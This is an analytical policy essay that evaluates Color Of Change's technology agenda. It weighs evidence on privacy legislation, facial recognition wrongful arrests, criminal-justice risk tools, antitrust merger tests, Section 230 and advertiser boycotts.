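Color Of Change took a clearer position in 2024, after a revised draft of the American Privacy Rights Act in June removed the bill's civil rights protections and algorithm audits. It joined more than 50 groups in declaring that the bill "should not advance" unless the committee restored them, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Civil Society Organizations Urge Markup Delay for Privacy Bill*. The committee canceled its vote and the bill died. The groups were willing to risk having no federal privacy law, and that outcome left people in states without their own privacy laws unprotected.

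The current proposal, the SECURE Data Act, is further from what Color Of Change wants. House Republicans introduced it on 22 April 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026). People could see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of targeted advertising and data sales, but they could not sue over violations. Companies would need consent for sensitive data. They would also have to limit collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose, so a company could collect more by disclosing more purposes.

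The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objects in its *Leadership Conference Letter to Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee* (2026) that the bill has no civil rights protections and that its consent rule has broad exceptions, including one for product development. It also cites a survey in which 61 percent of people had little or no understanding of what companies do with their data.

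Supporters reply that only 22 states have privacy laws, so people in the other 28 would gain rights they lack today. But the bill would also broadly preempt state law. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee handling the bill, said that Californians would lose their one-step deletion right. State attorneys general asked Congress in *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026) to set "a floor, not a ceiling". That approach would give people in the 28 states new rights without taking any away elsewhere, though businesses would still face different rules in different states. The bill had a subcommittee hearing in June and has not become law.

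### How a false match becomes an arrest

In 2018 a thief stole watches from a store in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through a face search, which returned an old driver's license photo of Robert Williams. Detroit police put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft itself. The contractor chose Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

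Three years later, six Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face search had matched gas station video to Woodruff's 2015 mugshot, and the victim had then picked the photo from a lineup. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. Williams and Woodruff are both Black.

The lineups only appeared to be independent confirmation. A face search finds the people in a database who most resemble the person in the image, so it can return a list of lookalikes even if the culprit isn't in the database. A witness who then sees one of these lookalikes beside five less similar people is likely to pick the lookalike, which gives the detective an apparent eyewitness.

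The risk of a false match grows with the size of the database. If software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, searching 5 million photos would produce about five false matches on average. If the error rate were ten times as high for one group, searching 5 million photos of people in that group would produce about 50.

Warnings and internal policies did not prevent these arrests. The state police wrote in their report on Williams that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. In 2019, Detroit restricted face searches to serious crimes, before officers arrested Woodruff. In a June 2024 settlement with Williams, the city agreed to stop making arrests based only on a face search or on a lineup that directly follows one. Color Of Change cites an article about the settlement but doesn't discuss whether rules like these could make a ban unnecessary.

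### Accuracy and the case for a ban

Color Of Change bases its claim of a wider pattern on a December 2019 report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests facial recognition software. NIST tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photos. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

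That is probably the basis for the statement in *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023) that people of color are "up to 100 times" more likely to be misidentified. That figure applies to the worst algorithms on a different task from the one-to-many searches that police run. On those searches, NIST found higher false match rates for Black women, but no detectable racial gap in some of the most accurate systems.

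The Security Industry Association, which opposed a federal ban, argues that good software has largely solved the problem. Using 2022 NIST data, it reported that the 20 best algorithms were 99.7 to 99.8 percent accurate for Black and white men and women. Such figures usually measure how often software recognizes the right person, but wrongful arrests start when it matches the wrong one. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2024 that false match rates were still higher for Black people and some other groups, though low in absolute terms.

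Police also don't necessarily use the best software. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system police there used to search mugshots. At one setting, searches for people who weren't in the database produced a false match 5.5 percent of the time for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people.

Facial recognition generates leads. New York police reported 2,510 possible matches in 2019, including 68 in murder cases, but a possible match may be wrong, and some of those cases would have been solved anyway. Research on the broader effects is mixed. A 2022 study by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues linked police use of the technology to wider racial gaps in arrests. Their 2024 study linked it to less violent crime, without wider racial gaps in arrests for violence. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences between cities could explain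 the results.

Better accuracy also doesn't resolve the objection to surveillance. In Jayapal's 2023 press release, India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called government face surveillance harmful even if it were "100% accurate". A perfect system could identify everyone at a protest or outside a clinic. If police put most of their cameras in Black neighborhoods, they would watch Black residents more closely even if error rates were equal across races.

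Federal immigration agents already use facial recognition on people they stop. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement does not let people opt out and keeps the data for 15 years. In February 2026, Markey and other Democrats introduced a bill to ban immigration agents from using the technology. The bill would also require deletion of data already collected, according to Ars Technica's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026).

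Color Of Change isn't consistent about which argument it relies on. One passage of the updated agenda calls for a ban on "discriminatory" facial recognition, which would allow a system that is equally accurate across racial groups, but the list of demands calls for a ban on all use by law enforcement. The arrests in Detroit support strict rules on evidence at least as well as they support a ban. The case for a complete ban depends more on objections to surveillance, and the agenda would be clearer if it said so.

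Color Of Change endorsed the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023, which would stop federal agencies from using the technology until Congress passed a law allowing it. The bill would also withhold certain federal grants from states and cities without their own moratorium, but it would not directly ban local police, including Detroit's, from using the technology. An earlier version never left committee, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers Renew Effort to Ban Federal Agencies from Using Facial Recognition Tech* (2021) noted, and the 2023 version expired in January 2025.

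### AI in policing, bail, sentencing and parole

The updated agenda would also ban AI that makes or influences decisions in predictive policing, pretrial risk assessment, sentencing and parole. Predictive policing forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. Pretrial risk assessments estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released, and similar scores inform sentencing and parole. Judges could not consult these scores, because the ban also covers AI that only influences decisions.

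Color Of Change writes that public pressure ended two Los Angeles predictive policing programs, LASER and PredPol, after it became clear that they discriminated. It cites an April 2019 article about the end of LASER, but the police didn't drop PredPol until a year later, and the chief blamed budget cuts. The general concern is still sound, since software trained on arrest records can send officers back to the neighborhoods they already patrol most, where they make more arrests that are then added to the data.

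The evidence on pretrial tools is more extensive. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in one Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims can be true, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved mathematically.

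The best argument against a ban is that judges also make mistakes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, used New York City records to simulate judges following an algorithm. It estimated that this could cut jailing by up to 42 percent without increasing missed court dates, while also reducing racial disparities.

In practice, judges often don't follow risk scores. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that a Kentucky law requiring judges to consider the scores led to only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to old habits. New Jersey had better results after it adopted a risk tool and nearly eliminated cash bail in 2017. Its pretrial jail population was 44 percent lower at the end of 2018 than three years earlier, though the end of cash bail may explain much of that fall. Black people's share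 of the jail population hardly changed.

These results suggest that banning risk scores would do little for defendants unless states also changed their bail rules, which the agenda does not address. The agenda also doesn't define AI, so it is unclear whether the term covers New Jersey's tool, which adds up points for nine factors, such as age and past convictions, and could be calculated by hand. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Color Of Change endorses, is milder than the agenda and would allow algorithms in criminal justice, subject to its rules on audits and discrimination.

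## Antitrust, platform liability and pressure on companies

Color Of Change argues that a technology company with few competitors and little legal liability has little reason to treat Black users, sellers and workers well. It therefore proposes both using antitrust law, which limits how companies gain and use market power, and changing Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post.

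### The antitrust demands

The antitrust section of the 2022 agenda starts with a ban on self-preferencing, where a platform favors its own products over those of competitors that depend on it. Amazon, for example, sells its own batteries and decides where rival batteries appear in search results. Color Of Change would also prohibit "conflicts of interest", a term it doesn't define. Read broadly, this prohibition would stop a company from both running a marketplace and selling on it, which goes much further than requiring fair rankings.

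The agenda next addresses data portability, the ability to take one's data to another service, and interoperability, the ability of separate services to work together, as email providers do. Portability alone would do little for many small businesses. A salon owner could download a list of Facebook followers, but the followers would still be on Facebook. Interoperability would let the owner reach them from another service. It would also have helped during the 2021 Facebook outage, one of the agenda's examples, which cut small businesses off from their customers.

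Color Of Change also wants the FTC and the Justice Department to reverse anticompetitive mergers and to consider a company's effect on Black communities when deciding whether it is a monopoly. It wants the agencies to reject new mergers that disproportionately harm Black communities, including workers and small business owners. The agenda's example of a harmful takeover comes from an article about Diapers.com, which Amazon undercut on price and agreed to buy in 2010. Amazon closed the site in 2017, so a later order undoing the merger could not have restored it as a competitor.

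The government can already sue to undo a merger, but these cases are hard to win. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta, finding that the FTC had not proved that the company currently held a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube.

### One merger under two tests

Suppose an online marketplace with 12 percent of national sales wants to buy a rival with 6 percent for $400 million. Five other marketplaces hold 20, 18, 16, 14 and 14 percent. Regulators usually start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. The merger would raise it by 144 points, from 1,552 to 1,696. Under federal guidelines from 2023, regulators presume harm when a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves either the HHI above 1,800 or the merged company with more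 than 30 percent of the market. This merger would probably pass, unless other evidence showed that the two companies were especially close rivals.

Now suppose the buyer plans to close the smaller company's warehouse in a mostly Black city, and 300 of the 400 workers who would lose their jobs are Black. In an ordinary review, these layoffs would count against the merger only if they resulted from less competition, for example because local warehouse workers had too few employers left to choose from. Under the 2022 agenda's test, regulators could reject the merger because Black workers make up only 30 percent of the two companies' combined staff but would bear 75 percent of the job losses.

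The two tests would often produce the same result. If the companies held 35 and 25 percent of a narrower market, such as online sales of Black hair care products, the HHI would rise by 1,750 points. Ordinary review would probably stop that merger without considering race. The agenda's test matters most when the harm comes from something other than lost competition.

Color Of Change doesn't explain how regulators should weigh conflicting effects. For example, if a merger eliminated 300 jobs but saved a million Black shoppers $10 a year each, regulators would have to compare the lost jobs with $10 million in annual savings.

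### Is merger review the right tool?

Many antitrust specialists would object that the law protects competition and is poorly suited to pursuing racial equity. Courts mostly ask whether a merger would raise prices or reduce output, quality or innovation. They have methods for estimating those effects but no comparable method for deciding how much racial harm is too much. Blocking the merger also wouldn't stop the smaller company from closing the warehouse a year later.

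Robinson, then Color Of Change's president, argued in *Warren, Jones Introduce Bicameral Legislation to Ban Anticompetitive Mergers* (2022), published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, that approving mergers without considering minority-owned businesses had become "a key driver of inequality". He gave no estimate of the effect. A better argument is that merger review already looks beyond competition in some industries. Bank regulators, for example, consider the needs of the communities the merging banks serve.

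The constitutional objection is more serious. When government treats people differently by race, courts require a compelling reason and a narrowly designed rule. The Supreme Court used that standard to end race-conscious college admissions in 2023, and in 2024 a federal judge in Texas barred a federal business agency from presuming that members of certain racial groups are disadvantaged. *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'* (Thakur, 2026) criticizes the Court for continuing in this direction in an April 2026 voting rights case. Courts would probably strike down a rule that blocked a merger for harming Black workers but allowed equal harm to white workers.

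Regulators could avoid most of this risk by counting harm to all workers, small sellers and low-income areas. They could then reject the hypothetical merger because it would eliminate 400 jobs, without knowing anyone's race. This approach would drop the explicit racial test but keep much of its practical effect.

Broad discretion could also work against Color Of Change. In May 2025 the FCC approved Verizon's purchase of Frontier, another internet provider, after Verizon agreed to end its diversity programs.

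### The Prohibiting Anticompetitive Mergers Act

Color Of Change endorsed the Prohibiting Anticompetitive Mergers Act, which Warren and Representative Mondaire Jones, a New York Democrat, introduced in March 2022. It would have banned mergers worth more than $5 billion and those that gave a company more than 33 percent of a product market or 25 percent of a labor market. The bill (U.S. Senate, *Prohibiting Anticompetitive Mergers Act of 2022*, 2022) would also have banned mergers that raised the HHI by more than 100 points to above 1,800. The 2023 guidelines use the same HHI thresholds but let companies argue that a particular merger is harmless.

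The bill would have let regulators reject a merger without first going to court and directed them to reject mergers that harm workers. Regulators could therefore have stopped the hypothetical merger, even though it falls below every threshold for a ban. The provision closest to the agenda's racial test applied to completed mergers. Regulators would have had to break up those that materially harmed minority-owned businesses, according to a summary from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Prohibiting Anticompetitive Mergers Act of 2022* (2022).

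The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Progressives Stake Out Aggressive Position in New Merger Legislation* (2022), called the bill perhaps the most aggressive federal proposal yet against consolidation. Its $5 billion limit would have blocked even mergers between companies that don't compete with each other. The bill expired in January 2023 without a vote in either chamber.

In April 2026 Booker, Warren and three other Democratic senators introduced a narrower successor, the CLEAN Mergers Act, which is pending. It would undo mergers of $10 billion or more completed during the current Trump administration unless the companies could show that the mergers did no harm. *Booker Introduces Legislation to Review and Unwind Anticompetitive Corporate Mergers*, from Senator Cory Booker's office, lists harms to competition, consumers and workers, with no separate test for race.

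### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

The updated agenda treats the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) as the minimum Congress should pass. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an earlier version 16 to 6 in January 2022, with six Republicans opposed. The committee didn't take up the 2023 version, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

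Grassley and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, reintroduced AICOA on 10 June 2026, which met half of Color Of Change's demand. Booker is a cosponsor. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice* doesn't list Color Of Change among the new bill's endorsers.

AICOA would cover platforms that reach 34 percent of Americans over 12, or about 95 million people a month, and whose owners average at least $175 billion in annual revenue. It would bar these platforms from unfairly favoring their own products, using a seller's private data to compete with that seller, or stopping businesses from moving their data elsewhere. They could still run a marketplace and sell on it, so the bill falls short of a broad ban on conflicts of interest.

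The government would need to show only a reasonable risk of more than minimal harm to competition, according to Truth on the Market's *AICOA Rises from the Grave Still Looking for a Theory of Harm* (2026), a critical analysis of the bill. A company that defended self-preferencing on privacy or security grounds would need "clear and convincing" evidence that the practice was necessary. Penalties would range from 1 to 10 percent of the company's US revenue during the violation, so a company with $200 billion in revenue over that period would owe at least $2 billion, even if the harm were small.

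More than 30 organizations and individuals, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the center-left think tank Third Way, signed ITIF's *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026). They object that the act selects companies by size without requiring proof of market power. They also compare it to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which they blame for higher costs and delayed products. The letter's cost estimates are weak evidence because they come from two trade groups that signed it.

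One signer, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, is harder to dismiss as an industry voice because he thinks current antitrust enforcement is too weak. In a review of the 2022 version, he argued that rules for a few "gatekeepers" condemn harmless conduct by those companies and miss harmful conduct by others.

The signers also argue that existing law works, since the government has won two cases against Google. But winning a case doesn't guarantee a strong remedy. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a federal judge rejected a breakup of Google's advertising technology business that month.

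In *The Case Against Outdated AICOA Bill Has Only Gotten Stronger* (2026), the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association cites more than $412 billion in US venture capital in the first half of 2026, mostly for AI companies. This is good evidence of competition in AI, but that competition does little for a shop that depends on Amazon for customers. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which endorses AICOA, estimated in 2023 that Amazon's fees took 45 percent of outside sellers' revenue, up from 19 percent in 2014.

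AICOA could also conflict with Color Of Change's demand for stronger content moderation. The bill would bar platforms from enforcing their terms of service unfairly in ways that harm competition, and Grassley presents it partly as a response to "censorship". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that the bill would give the Trump administration new power over moderation disputes, according to MLex's *US Big Tech bill turns content moderation disputes into antitrust enforcement* (2026). For example, a social network that Apple removed from its app store over racist posts might claim unfair treatment. The sponsors reply that AICOA does not let regulators dictate "content outcomes". The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a digital rights group, supports the bill. The Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, has not voted on it.

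### Section 230 and recommendation algorithms

In 2022 Color Of Change proposed tackling disinformation by regulating "optimization algorithms", the software that selects posts to keep people watching and clicking. Independent assessors would examine these algorithms, and platforms would disclose more data to regulators. The group called dealing "primarily with content liability" a fake solution.

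The updated agenda relies more on liability. Color Of Change wants platforms to lose Section 230 protection when their paid ads or targeting tools harm Black communities, for example by suppressing votes or blocking access to housing or jobs. They would also lose it when their recommendations connect users to hate groups or anti-Black content. This is consistent with the 2022 position only if platforms are liable for how they promote a post, not simply for hosting it.

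Without Section 230 protection, a platform would be liable only if a plaintiff showed that it broke another law. Discriminatory housing and job ads can already be illegal, so removing the protection could matter for those ads. In a 2019 study, *Discrimination through Optimization*, Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought Facebook job ads with identical targeting. Facebook's delivery system showed the ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was 72 percent white and the ads for taxi jobs to one that was 75 percent Black.

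Some of these cases can proceed under current law. In 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit over housing ads and agreed to change how it delivers them, with court oversight due to end in June 2026. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not protect Facebook's ad-targeting tools in another housing case.

The change would do less about hate groups because the First Amendment protects most racist speech. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, also in 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over Islamic State content on social media without relying on Section 230, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown that the platforms knowingly helped with the attack. To make platforms liable for recommending hate groups, Congress would probably have to create a new legal duty, which would face a First Amendment challenge.

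Civil liberties groups have long warned that platforms facing more liability will remove lawful posts to be safe. After Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 to fight sex trafficking, Craigslist closed its entire personals section. Black activists have particular reason to worry because, as Thakur notes, automated systems can mistake posts about racism for racist posts. In its updated agenda, Color Of Change also objects to broad removal policies that silence activists, and cites reports that platforms removed or hid Black activists' posts during the 2020 protests.

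Risky posts may reach almost nobody if platforms never recommend them, though Color Of Change could reply that its proposal concerns ads and recommendations, so platforms could leave those posts up. A narrow rule on discriminatory ads would avoid most of this problem, unlike a rule against recommending "anti-Black content", a term the agenda doesn't define.

### Would more competition reduce misinformation?

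The 2022 agenda lists a reduction in misinformation among the expected results of antitrust reform. This is plausible if users and advertisers leave platforms that spread falsehoods, since the threat of losing them would give companies a reason to improve. But platforms also compete for attention, and false or inflammatory posts can attract it. Gab and Parler attracted users by promising lighter moderation.

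Competition from TikTok led Meta to show more algorithmically recommended video. By the time of the 2025 Meta ruling, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook viewing friends' posts. Competition had increased the use of the kind of algorithm that Color Of Change wants to regulate. This doesn't show that misinformation increased, but it is a good reason to doubt that competition alone would reduce it.

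The evidence for regulating the algorithms is stronger, though mixed. A 2025 study by Smitha Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified angry posts and hostility toward political opponents. In a 2023 experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. Users saw more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content, but their political attitudes did not clearly change. Critics later noted that Facebook had temporarily changed its standard algorithm during the study, which complicates the comparison.

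More competition could still help Black users by giving them other platforms to choose from. Blacksky, a social media community built around Black users, sets its own moderation rules. Interoperability would make such communities more useful by letting their members reach people on larger platforms.

### Campaigns against companies

Color Of Change has also pressed companies to make changes that Congress hasn't required. In 2020 it helped lead Stop Hate for Profit, a boycott in which more than 1,000 companies agreed to stop advertising on Facebook for July. Color Of Change writes that the boycott forced Facebook to release its final civil rights audit and to commit to creating a vice president for civil rights. Facebook did both, but it had started the audit in 2018 and published two interim reports before the boycott. Earlier pressure from civil rights groups probably did more to bring about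 the audit.

Facebook's revenue still grew 22 percent in the quarter that began that July. The company filled the civil rights post in January 2021. Four years later, Meta loosened its hate speech rules, ended its US fact-checking program and closed its main diversity programs. The audit remains public, but Meta has reversed much of the policy direction the campaign sought.

The Twitter campaign achieved less. In November 2022 Robinson and other civil rights leaders met Musk. According to Color Of Change, he initially agreed not to reinstate users banned for inciting violence or hate, to keep the teams protecting the midterm elections, and to explain his planned content moderation council. Musk restored Donald Trump's account later that month and soon announced a wider amnesty. He never formed the council, and in 2023 he confirmed that the election integrity team was gone.

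Color Of Change also takes credit for delaying Twitter's paid check marks until after the midterms. Twitter did delay them, but its employees had also raised concerns about impersonation, so the cause is uncertain. The concern was justified, because impersonators bought check marks as soon as sales began and Twitter had to pause sales. The organization's claim that hate speech rose 500 percent in the first 12 hours of Musk's ownership is too broad, because the widely reported figure, from the Network Contagion Research Institute, was for a single racial slur.

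Advertising boycotts have since become harder to organize. In June 2025 the FTC let the advertising company Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that it not coordinate boycotts of media outlets over their political views. Individual advertisers can still choose where to advertise, so Color Of Change can keep pressing them one at a time.

Color Of Change also claims to have persuaded two AI companies, Anthropic and the voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs, to expand their election policies to address attempts to target Black voters. Both had other reasons to act before the 2024 election. In January 2024, someone used ElevenLabs' software to imitate President Biden in robocalls telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. In 2025, Anthropic replaced its broad ban on campaign content with narrower rules against deceptive and disruptive uses. Color Of Change doesn't quote the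 policy language it obtained from either company, so outsiders can't tell how much that language changed the policies or whether it is still in force.
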